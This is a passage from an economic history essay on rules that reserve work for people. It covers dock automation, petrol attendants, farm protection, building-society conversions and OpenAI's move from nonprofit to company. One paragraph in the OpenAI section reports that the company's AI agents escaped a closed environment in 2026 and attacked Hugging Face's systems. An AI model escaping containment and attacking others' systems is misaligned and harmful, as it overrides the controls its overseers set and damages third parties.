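| Automated truck gates | New systems need an agreement on staffing, unless they are minor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Automated or remote yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, with operators | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Driverless vehicles in the terminal | Banned if no person is involved | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Remote ship-to-shore cranes | Banned | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The union has no veto over most other technology. An employer must notify it before buying anything that affects staffing, and the two sides then have 120 days to agree locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. A terminal that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and dockworkers may stop work if it refuses to admit the violation.

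The union has also shared in the savings from machines since 1960. An arbitration award that year made shipping lines pay up to a dollar a ton on containers that people outside the union had packed or unpacked. Similar charges had reached $5.10 a ton by 2015. The union and the employers then cut them to 55 cents a ton for Caribbean trade through several southern ports, because the full charge made it hard for the lines there to compete.

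### Whether automated ports do better

The contract creates a cost gap only if automated terminals are cheaper overall. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* describes a 2017 survey of more than 40 people in the industry, who reported that automation cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent but lowered productivity by 7 to 15 per cent. One executive said that ship-to-shore cranes made just over 20 moves an hour at fully automated terminals, compared with more than 35 at many conventional ones. Four cranes unloading 2,000 containers would take about 14 hours at 37 moves an hour each and about 23 hours at 22, so the automated terminal would save on wages but keep the ship nine hours longer.

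McKinsey calculated that a new automated terminal needed operating costs 25 per cent below those of a conventional terminal to justify the investment, or costs 10 per cent lower and productivity 30 per cent higher. Some terminals in the survey would have met the first condition, but the slower work makes it doubtful that even those justified the investment.

Later research is more favourable. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, surveyed managers of 32 automated terminals and found that most of the expected benefits materialised. The managers had underestimated the gains in land use and in how quickly trucks could leave, but had overestimated the savings per container. They were, however, judging projects that their own companies had chosen.

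Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another said automation had doubled its capacity and made it the most productive terminal in the country. Several said recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years, by which time the machines would be near the end of their lives. GAO found too little data to draw broad conclusions. Its interviews also suggest union contracts are only one reason American ports automate less, since most handle too few containers to pay for the equipment.

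An employer-funded study and a union-funded study of automation at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach disagree. According to APM Research Lab, the employers' study found that containers moved twice as fast after automation, while the union's attributed the gain to larger terminals and cargo diverted from elsewhere. SupplyChainBrain reports that the union's study also attributed the loss of about 600 of some 13,000 jobs, or nearly 5 per cent, to automation.

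The ban on full automation may therefore have cost Atlantic and Gulf ports little so far, but that could change quickly if the machines improve. Keeping people on the ground also puts them at risk of injury. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it automated its yard cranes and none in the months since.

### New Jersey's petrol attendants

New Jersey has barred drivers from filling their own cars since 1949. The official reason was fire safety, but by most accounts the ban followed a price war, in which a station owner let drivers serve themselves for a few cents less a gallon and his rivals asked the legislature to stop him. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951.

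Using American census records, Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek (2017) found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than other stations. Vitor Melo studied rural Oregon counties that allowed self-service in 2018 and estimated that the earlier ban had raised petrol prices by about 4 cents a gallon.

Four cents a gallon would not cover the wages of someone hired just to stand at the pumps. A station that sells 100,000 gallons a month would collect an extra $4,000. At about $16 an hour, that pays for fewer than one and a half full-time attendants, while a station open 16 hours a day needs nearly three to cover every shift. Attendants probably also do other work, such as taking payments, or the owner absorbs part of the cost. The ban therefore seems to preserve one or two jobs at a typical station and to cost a driver who buys 500 gallons a year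 about $20.

Drivers in New Jersey have had little reason to notice even that. Until 2016 the state's petrol tax was among the lowest in the country, so fuel there was cheap despite the attendants. Many residents also like the service. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, nearly three quarters said they would rather have someone else fill the car.

Oregon ended its ban on self-service petrol in 2023, after suspending it during the pandemic and a severe heatwave. Station owners said they could not find enough attendants. The new law still requires stations in the more populous counties to staff at least half of their open pumps and to charge the same price at all of them, so customers who serve themselves help pay for the attendants.

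### Rice in Japan, sheep in New Zealand

Farming is the usual example of an industry that governments protect for generations. Japan charges a tariff of 341 yen a kilogram on rice imports above a quota, which for decades more than doubled the price of foreign rice and kept nearly all of it out. From 1970 the government also paid farmers to grow less rice, to keep the price high.

These policies kept rice fields in use, but the number of people in Japan whose main work was farming still fell from about 2.4 million in 2000 to about 1 million in 2025, when their average age was over 67. Farmers' children mostly found better pay elsewhere, and small plots that suited a part-time owner gave an heir little reason to return. The decline would probably have been faster without protection, but nobody can measure by how much.

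The policy of growing less rice also left little spare supply. After a poor harvest in 2023 and a surge in demand, the shop price of rice roughly doubled between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The government released emergency stocks. Home-grown rice had become so expensive that some companies could pay the full tariff, which had seemed prohibitive, and still sell foreign rice.

New Zealand took the opposite course. In 1984 farmers got about a third of their receipts from state support, and a new Labour government removed nearly all of it within a few years. Officials feared that about 8,000 farms, or one in ten, would fail. By the most widely quoted estimate, about 800 failed. But land prices collapsed, many families left with heavy debts, and meat-processing works closed in towns that had few other jobs. The state still gave some help through its Rural Bank, which wrote off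 part of what many farmers owed.

The farms that survived changed what they produced. New Zealand had about 70 million sheep in 1982 and fewer than 25 million in 2024, while the number of dairy cows roughly doubled. Subsidies had paid farmers to keep more sheep than buyers wanted at full cost. New Zealand's farmers had a competitive export business to fall back on, which Japan's small rice growers mostly lack, so the same shock would probably close far more farms in Japan.

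### A guaranteed share of a shrinking trade

The number of jobs in reserved work depends on how much of the service people buy, what share the rule reserves and how much labour each unit takes:

jobs = volume × reserved share × labour per unit

Most reservations guarantee a group's share of the work but not the amount of work. The Jones Act gives American ships all the cargo that moves by sea between American ports, but much of it can travel by train, truck or pipeline instead. East Coast states also import fuel from across the Atlantic that Texas could supply, and lumber from western Canada that Oregon could supply. The fleet had 100 per cent of its reserved market in both 2000 and 2019, but it had about half as many ships in 2019.

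New Jersey's rule faces the same problem, because drivers of electric cars plug them in themselves. As electric cars replace petrol ones, attendants lose work even if the law stays the same.

Dockworkers are in a stronger position because most goods that the eastern United States imports by sea cannot practically avoid its ports, and because the dockworkers' contract fixes some of the labour per machine as well as the share. Even so, they could not stop the shipping container from eliminating most of the work of loading loose cargo in the 1960s and 1970s. In New York the union won a guaranteed yearly income for existing dockworkers who no longer had enough to do, but the contract did not preserve their jobs for later workers, and the workforce shrank as they retired.

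Reserved work can last for generations, and its workers may earn well throughout. But in these cases the rule alone did not keep the trade from shrinking.

### Reserving tasks against AI

American states have begun to reserve some tasks for people rather than AI. Illinois passed the clearest of these laws in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy through AI and bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's consent, tasks such as keeping records. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law that year, with fines of up to $15,000.

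The Illinois law reserves therapy for human therapists but has little control over how much of it people seek. It exempts self-help material and religious counselling, and a person who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce is not formally receiving therapy. If enough people find that sufficient, therapists will keep their monopoly but lose clients. Chatbots could also attract people who would never have seen a therapist, so the effect on therapists' work is hard to predict.

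Other laws reserve a decision, rather than a service, for people. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. A similar rule took effect in Arizona in July 2026. The effect of such rules depends on how long the professional spends on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file.

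Attempts to reserve driving for people have had less success. Kentucky required a human driver in heavy automated vehicles, but only until the end of July 2026. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have put a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, and New York's governor vetoed a bill in December 2025 that would have required two-person crews on subway trains. Truck and train operators would clearly save money with smaller crews, and they lobby against such requirements. State laws also face federal pressure, since President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules that he considered too burdensome.

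A US federal rule of April 2024 generally requires two people on board freight trains, although railways can apply to run with one. The rule protects the second job more than anyone's skill. On many long freight trains, software already sets the throttle for much of the journey, and a separate system can stop the train if the driver misses a signal. Two people may therefore ride in the cab for years while driving by hand less and less.

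## Britain's building societies: how member-owned lenders became banks

Some shelters from selection by profit end because the people they serve vote to end them. Whereas Chinese officials chose which state firms to sell, millions of British savers and home buyers voted to turn their own lenders into banks, and most received shares or cash in return.

A building society takes savings and lends them to people buying homes. It belongs to its customers, who usually have one vote each however much they save or borrow. The Building Societies Association's *The history of building societies* dates the first known society to 1775, when Richard Ketley's society met at an inn in Birmingham. Early societies were savings clubs that closed once every member had a house. From 1845, "permanent" societies also took money from savers who did not want a house, so they could keep lending indefinitely.

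### Where the shelter came from

A building society has no outside shareholders to pay. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001), a study partly funded by the societies' trade association, explains that this lets a society charge borrowers less and pay savers more than a bank with the same running costs, or build up reserves. By the mid-1990s the societies had accumulated about £16 billion in reserves over 150 years. They paid no interest on this money, so each generation of members inherited a cheaper lender.

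Between 1955 and 1980 the societies also faced little competition. Banks lent little for house purchase, and the societies ran a cartel that set interest rates, so customers bore the cost of any inefficiency. Under an Act of 1962, a society could exist only to raise money from its members and lend it to members against property, which kept managers out of riskier businesses.

Members could not easily get at the reserves. A saver who left received only their savings and interest. Members could dissolve a healthy society only if three quarters of them, holding two thirds of the shares, signed a document. Cook and colleagues therefore compare the societies to nonprofits.

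The societies don't seem to have wasted much under this protection. Cook and colleagues cite figures showing that the societies' costs were lower relative to income than banks' from 1970 to 1994. Banks ran services that cost more to provide, such as current accounts, so the comparison somewhat overstates the societies' efficiency.

Banks entered the mortgage market in the early 1980s, and the cartel broke down in 1984, according to the Bank of England paper *A model of building society interest rate setting*. The societies asked Parliament for more freedom to compete.

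### The 1986 Act and the first conversion

The *Building Societies Act 1986* gave building societies some of that freedom. It also allowed a society to transfer its business to a company with shareholders, a change called demutualisation. This needed the approval of a simple majority of the borrowers who voted and three quarters of the savers who voted, and at least 20 per cent of eligible savers had to vote. At the time, people in the industry expected at most a handful of societies to convert.

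Parliament also included a waiting period to deter people from joining just to collect a payment. If a conversion gave members a right to shares "in priority to other subscribers", only people who had been members for two years could receive it. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to all its members and asked a court whether it could. The court ruled in 1989 that newer members could receive shares as long as they had priority only over the general public. After that, someone who heard a rumour of conversion could open an account and profit.

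Abbey National became a bank that July, and nine other societies followed between 1995 and 2000. The table draws on the Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies*.

| Society | Left the sector | How | Owner at the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | July 1989 | Became a bank | Santander, since 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | August 1995 | Sale to Lloyds Bank | Lloyds |
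| National & Provincial | August 1996 | Sale to Abbey National | Santander |
| Alliance & Leicester | April 1997 | Became a bank | Santander, since October 2008 |
| Halifax | June 1997 | Became a bank | HBOS, which Lloyds had agreed to buy |
| Woolwich | July 1997 | Became a bank | Barclays, since 2000 |
| Bristol & West | July 1997 | Sale to Bank of Ireland | Bank of Ireland, without the branches and savings business |
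| Northern Rock | October 1997 | Became a bank | The British government |
| Birmingham Midshires | April 1999 | Sale to Halifax | HBOS |
| Bradford & Bingley | December 2000 | Became a bank | The government (mortgages) and Santander (savings) |

The conversions from 1995 to 1999 alone took two thirds of the assets that building societies had held in 1994 out of the sector.

The Independent's *Who shares in the great pay-out?* (1999) lists what members received. Abbey National gave each of its 5 million members 100 shares worth £130. Later payments were much larger. Halifax gave 7.6 million people an average of about £2,500 in shares, Northern Rock gave nearly 900,000 savers about £2,300 each, and Woolwich gave 2.5 million people just over £1,500 each.

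The windfalls came only partly from reserves. Investors valued Halifax at £18.4 billion, more than the reserves of the whole sector, because they were also paying for its future profits. A bank can raise its profits by charging borrowers more and paying savers less, so members or later customers would have to pay back part of each windfall through worse rates.

### A thousand pounds now or a small saving every year

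Suppose a society has 1 million members, of whom 800,000 are savers and 200,000 are borrowers. Its reserves are £1,000 million, enough to give each member £1,000 if shared out. Savings and mortgages each total £12 billion. Because the society pays no dividends, it offers both savers and borrowers rates a quarter of a percentage point better than a bank's. The combined advantage of half a point is about the difference the accountants KPMG found in 1999 between the margins of societies and large banks.

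| Effect of conversion on the average member | Saver | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Amount saved or borrowed | £15,000 | £60,000 |
| Yearly benefit of membership, lost | -£37.50 | -£150 |
| Yearly interest on the £1,000 at 5% | +£50 | +£50 |
| Net effect each year | +£12.50 | -£100 |

The savers together gain £10 million a year and the borrowers lose £20 million, so members as a group are worse off, even though four out of five gain. The people who built up the reserves and have since left or died get nothing, and people who would have joined later lose the benefit without a vote.

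Borrowers could veto a conversion in a separate vote, but this protected them only weakly. In this example, a borrower with less than about eight years left on the mortgage gains from the conversion. Each of the others could take the £1,000 and move their loan to a society that had not converted, but only while enough such societies remained.

Savers with small accounts had the most to gain. A person with £100 in a society would lose 25p a year when it converted, but would gain £1,000. Anyone could join, so people opened accounts with the minimum deposit in one society after another and pressed for conversion. The newspapers called them carpetbaggers.

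Until 1999, managers had started every conversion, and they had personal reasons to do so. The law protected a newly converted bank from takeover for up to five years. When Lloyds agreed to buy Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. *Conversion, Performance and Executive Compensation in UK Building Societies* found that directors' pay rose sharply after conversion, that company performance did not justify the rises, and that the prospect of higher pay may have been a motive for converting.

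Several boards said they needed to convert to raise capital, since a society could get it only from retained profits and certain kinds of debt. But analysts reported in 1999 that the societies that converted had been better capitalised than those that did not, and had tried to reduce their capital afterwards. Restrictions on what societies could do were a more plausible reason to convert, at least for the largest ones.

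Bradford & Bingley's members voted in April 1999 to convert the society into a bank, against the board's advice. Of those who voted, 62 per cent were in favour, although 60 per cent of the borrowers who voted wanted it to remain a society. The vote fell short of the legal threshold, but the board began the formal process anyway. Supporters had expected an average payment of £2,000, but members received 250 shares each, worth £610 at the end of the first day's trading.

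### How the remaining societies defended themselves

The simplest defence against people joining to collect a windfall was the charitable assignment. Many societies required new members to sign this agreement, which sent any payment due to them from a conversion to charity. In the example, the person with £100 would then gain only the 25p a year. Existing members kept their claim, so the defence grew stronger as new members replaced them.

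The government made the vote harder to win. HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* raised the turnout required among savers from 20 to 50 per cent. In a society with 1 million eligible savers, this increased the minimum number of votes needed in favour from 150,000 to 375,000. In 1999 Parliament also increased the number of members needed to put a resolution to a meeting. Some boards suspended the membership of suspected carpetbaggers.

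Members of Nationwide, the largest remaining society, and of Britannia voted against conversion. Nationwide had campaigned on its lower mortgage rates, a visible benefit that members could weigh against a windfall. Around 40 societies remain, many of them small and local. Cook and colleagues suggest that smaller societies accept the legal restrictions more readily because they are less interested in other kinds of business.

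One vote by its members can end a building society's shelter from selection by profit, but it is much harder to found a new society, which would have to meet capital requirements without inherited reserves. By 2001, the only society founded in recent decades was the Ecology Building Society, which dates from 1981.

### Prices and risk after conversion

Customers of the converted societies got worse rates. Heffernan (2005), in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, used monthly interest rates from 1995 to 2001 and found that savings rates were permanently lower and mortgage rates permanently higher after conversion. Surveys from the time also found that, among the 30 largest lenders in 1998, nine of the ten cheapest were building societies and nine of the ten most expensive were banks.

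The remaining societies were eager to show the value of membership, so part of this price gap may have been a temporary effort to fend off conversion. KPMG found that their capital had fallen slightly as they accepted lower profits. But in 1997 the investment bank SBC Warburg Dillon Read estimated that four of the largest could keep up their pricing indefinitely, and the others for nine to 34 years.

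Some customers left once they had been paid. The Independent reported that Halifax's share of net mortgage lending fell from 11 to 6 per cent, and that savers withdrew £615 million more than they deposited in 1997, after a net inflow of £2.3 billion the year before. The new banks blamed people who had kept small accounts or mortgages only until the windfall arrived.

For several years the conversions seemed to work for shareholders. In 2006 Northern Rock, a fast-growing former building society, told the trade magazine MPA, "It is clear that mutual status does not encourage efficiency." Its growth depended on borrowing from financial markets. A building society must raise at least half its funds from members, but a bank has no such limit, and by the summer of 2007 savers' deposits supplied less than a quarter of Northern Rock's funds. When the markets stopped lending that August, the bank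 ran short of cash. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

*Organizational form, business strategies and the demise of demutualized building societies* (Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, 2018) compares the converted societies with other lenders from 1987 to 2007. It finds that the converts had adopted riskier funding and lending strategies and that their capital had weakened. It describes all the converts as failures. That description fits Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley and HBOS better than Woolwich, which Barclays bought in 2000, well before the financial crisis.

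Member ownership did not prevent bad lending either. The Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009 after losses on commercial property, and the Bank of England transferred its savings, branches and home loans to Nationwide. But the limit on market funding, which many managers had wanted to escape, protected customers by preventing any society from copying Northern Rock's strategy in full.

### Nationwide's branches

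Parts of two converted societies have since returned to member ownership. Britannia bought Bristol & West's branches and savings business in 2005. Virgin Money took over Northern Rock's savings and mortgage bank in 2012, and Nationwide bought Virgin Money for £2.9 billion in October 2024. Virgin Money's customers did not automatically become Nationwide members. Nationwide's members did not get a vote on the purchase, which shows that a society's board can make very large decisions without asking its owners.

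Nationwide also spends money on keeping branches open, while most of its rivals are closing theirs. Banks and building societies have closed 6,561 branches since January 2015, according to figures from the consumer group Which? cited in Nationwide (2025). In the same document, Nationwide promised to keep all 696 Nationwide and Virgin Money branches open until at least 2030. Nationwide (2022) had promised only that no town or city with a branch would lose its last one before 2024. By May 2026 Nationwide had the last branch in 155 places, and 6.7 million people had used its branches in 2025, according to Nationwide (2026).

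All members pay for the branch network, including those who never visit a branch. LBC's *Nationwide hails current account record as payouts prove popular* reports that Nationwide paid £100 each to about 4.4 million members in the summer of 2026, a total of £440 million, and still made a half-year profit of £673 million before tax. If each branch cost £500,000 a year to run, an illustrative figure, the network would cost about £350 million a year. Closing it would free enough money to pay each of those members roughly another £80 a year, so members face a temptation similar to the one in the 1990s, but smaller.

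The branches also bring in business, which makes their net cost hard to work out. In towns where Nationwide became the last branch in 2025, it opened 29 per cent more current accounts than a year earlier. Between April and June 2026 it gained 23,636 more customers through the national switching service than it lost, the largest net gain listed in LBC's *Big jump in number of customers switching current accounts, figures show* (2026). Halifax, now a Lloyds brand, lost 20,728. Nationwide credits its branches and its payments to members, but it was also offering £175 to people who switched.

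The promise covers buildings rather than jobs. Nationwide announced 600 job cuts in June 2026 and another 275 in October, according to UA.News' *Nationwide to cut 275 jobs after Virgin Money takeover*, which relays a report in the Guardian. Nationwide said the October cuts would spare staff who serve customers directly and were unrelated to AI. It has not promised to keep a minimum number of staff in each branch or to let them decide who gets a loan. Lenders already use credit-scoring software for many of those decisions, and a branch can stay open while its staff do little more than explain the result.

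## OpenAI, 2015 to 2026: a nonprofit that needed investors

Members of a building society could vote to share out its reserves because they owned it. A charity has no owners who could do this, so managers who want to bring in investors have to find another way. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and took ten years to do so. By October 2025, Microsoft, other investors and staff held 74 per cent of the shares in its business, though the charity still appoints the directors.

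A for-profit conversion transfers a nonprofit's business, or control of it, to an entity that can pay profits to owners. Many American health insurers and hospitals converted in the 1990s, and a California insurer became the best-known example of what a charity should receive in return.

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that had long benefited from tax exemptions. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept the rest. Its managers argued that it owed charity nothing, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled WellPoint.

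Charitable trust law made this hard to defend. A charity must always use its assets for the purpose for which it raised them. It may sell its business, but it must receive fair value and use the money for a similar purpose. State officials enforce the rule, since a charity has no shareholders to object to a low price. Blue Cross reportedly first offered about $100 million over many years, but consumer groups and the state regulator pressed for far more. In 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and shares worth over $3 billion, and WellPoint became an ordinary company.

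The settlement preserved the money, and the two foundations still pay for health programmes in California, but they have no say over the insurer, which now belongs to Elevance Health. The HealthCare Foundation at first held a large block of WellPoint shares, but agreements limited how it could vote them and required it to sell most of them. Paying fair value also does not ensure that the new owner runs the business well, which mattered a great deal in American hospitals that changed hands.

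### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its certificate of incorporation dedicated it to AI that would benefit the public and ruled out private gain. The founders said they had $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

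Larger AI models worked better, but they needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary in which investors and staff could share profits up to a cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and most board members could not hold a stake in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later. Musk had left the board in 2018. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers later produced evidence that he had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed major investors.

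The nondistribution constraint still applied to the charity, but the people whose work the charity depended on now received part of their pay as a share in the subsidiary's future profits.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not need the consent of Microsoft or any other investor to do so. Within days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. The board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

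Sam Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' stakes to investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The nonprofit had full legal control of the company, but the company's value depended on employees who could all leave at once.

Money was probably not the only motive, since many employees were loyal to Altman and the board never explained its decision in any detail. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or finances. The episode therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the board had tried to stop a dangerous product and given clear reasons.

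### Why the cap did not last

The cost of computing was the strongest reason to change the structure. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash that year and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, the roughly $135 million it had received in donations would last a little over a day.

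The cap made such sums harder to raise. Suppose an investor sees a 5 per cent chance that a stake in an AI company will grow thirtyfold and a 95 per cent chance that it will become worthless. Each dollar returns $1.50 on average without a cap, but 50 cents if returns are capped at ten times the investment, so the investor does better to keep the money. The same reasoning applies to an engineer choosing between a capped stake at OpenAI and uncapped shares at a rival.

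Competition also made it risky for OpenAI to wait for donors or cheaper computers. In the autumn of 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to Inc. Russia, which cited The Information. OpenAI had anticipated this pressure in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

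Investors used their bargaining power to push OpenAI to restructure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that the Japanese group SoftBank approved $22.5 billion in October 2025 on condition that the restructuring went through. Investors covered OpenAI's losses, as the Hungarian state had covered those of its firms, but the investors expected a profit and could refuse to provide more money.

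### The first plan and its withdrawal

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Such a company has ordinary shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The new company would have controlled OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would have held shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health and education, a role much like that of the Blue Cross foundations.

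Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could both challenge the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and hired financial advisers for it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI gave up on removing the nonprofit's oversight after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it. OpenAI announced the change in May 2025.

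In February 2025 Musk led a group that bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. The board refused, but the bid made it difficult to call a settlement fair if it gave the charity much less.

### The shares and the special shares

OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalisation, a change in its share structure, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to substantial additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

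In exchange, the foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Suppose, for example, that the capped claims of all investors and staff had totaled $1 trillion.

| Total value to share out ($ billion) | Nonprofit's part with caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,300, plus the warrant |

In this example, the foundation does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $1,350 billion. If AGI made the company worth many trillions, the old arrangement would have sent most of that wealth to the foundation. Officials therefore had to judge a trade of an uncertain but potentially vast sum for a large, more certain one. California's agreement with OpenAI relies on the company's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the foundation.

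The foundation alone holds the company's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors, so its control does not depend on its 26 per cent stake. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would need the foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create other shares that vote on directors, apart from limited exceptions such as shares it issues for acquisitions. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and give the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.

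### What the nonprofit could refuse, before and after

| Matter | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board ran the company and could dismiss its chief executive | The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who choose the chief executive |
| Directors' duties | The mission came before profit | On safety and security, only the mission counts; on other matters, directors also weigh shareholders' interests |
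| Stopping the release of an AI model | The nonprofit's safety committee could do it | The same committee can do it, even if the model meets the company's own limits on risk |
| Very large profits | The nonprofit received everything above the caps | Shareholders divide them in proportion to their shares |
| Microsoft's rights after AGI | The nonprofit's board could end them by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI | They continue until 2032, and an independent panel must verify the declaration |

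The last row comes from the new agreement with Microsoft, which also removed restrictions on how OpenAI could raise capital, as Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit lost a way to keep its most powerful technology from its largest investor, but it can still stop a release. Officials in both states secured that power in writing, which makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly.

The attorneys general also wanted some of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board. One is the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and may attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. OpenAI had one year to add a second.

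### How the foundation has used its powers

Six weeks before that deadline, in September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions and later advised the American government on AI. He also joined the safety committee. The foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Its announcement describes the committee's role but contains no example of a release the committee had stopped.

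*OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also reports that about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. These critics had opposed the structure from the start, but the count of directors is easy to check. Overlapping boards weaken supervision even if every director is honest, because a director who votes on one board to delay a product has to answer for the lost revenue on the other.

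In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critics report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks, shortly before the attack, and that California's attorney general opened an investigation afterward. The foundation's supervision did not prevent a serious failure, but the incident does not show how an ordinary company would have done, since other AI companies had similar incidents.

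The foundation has been more active in making grants. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and $167 billion in assets by the end of the year, making it the largest American charity by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times on the tax filing, also reports that it gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That $1 billion is about 0.6 per cent of its assets. American private foundations must generally spend about 5 per cent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, and it can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company.

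### Does control work without independent money?

Supporters of the new structure argue that a nonprofit with no money could not have influenced the development of AI at all. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its foundation can spend on its mission, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Senator Chris Coons praised the deal in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete. If OpenAI had relied only on donations, a rival with no charity controlling it would probably have led the field instead.

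Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did use its power when it dismissed Altman, but it had to reverse that decision within five days.

Nearly all of the foundation's wealth consists of claims on OpenAI, which is a further difficulty. If stopping a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation's shares, worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, would lose about $14 billion. That is 14 times the grants it approved in those eight months of 2026. The foundation could still pay for its programmes after such a loss, so it could stop a model more easily than the old nonprofit could. But directors who see funding cures for diseases as their main duty have a reason to avoid the loss.

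The foundation also depends on the company for knowledge. Its part-time directors need OpenAI's staff to explain how a model behaves, and the company's own compliance officer helps train them in their duties to the mission. Even the foundation's programme on AI resilience has an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, as its head (Fortune, 2026).

The Blue Cross case suggests a partial remedy. The HealthCare Foundation sold its WellPoint shares, which gave it money that did not depend on the insurer, but it had no control. The OpenAI Foundation could sell ordinary shares, keep its Class N shares and hire its own technical experts. It would then have less financial reason to avoid a confrontation. Staff could still threaten to leave, and they still hold shares that could lose value in a long delay.

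### Musk's lawsuit and the stock-market listing

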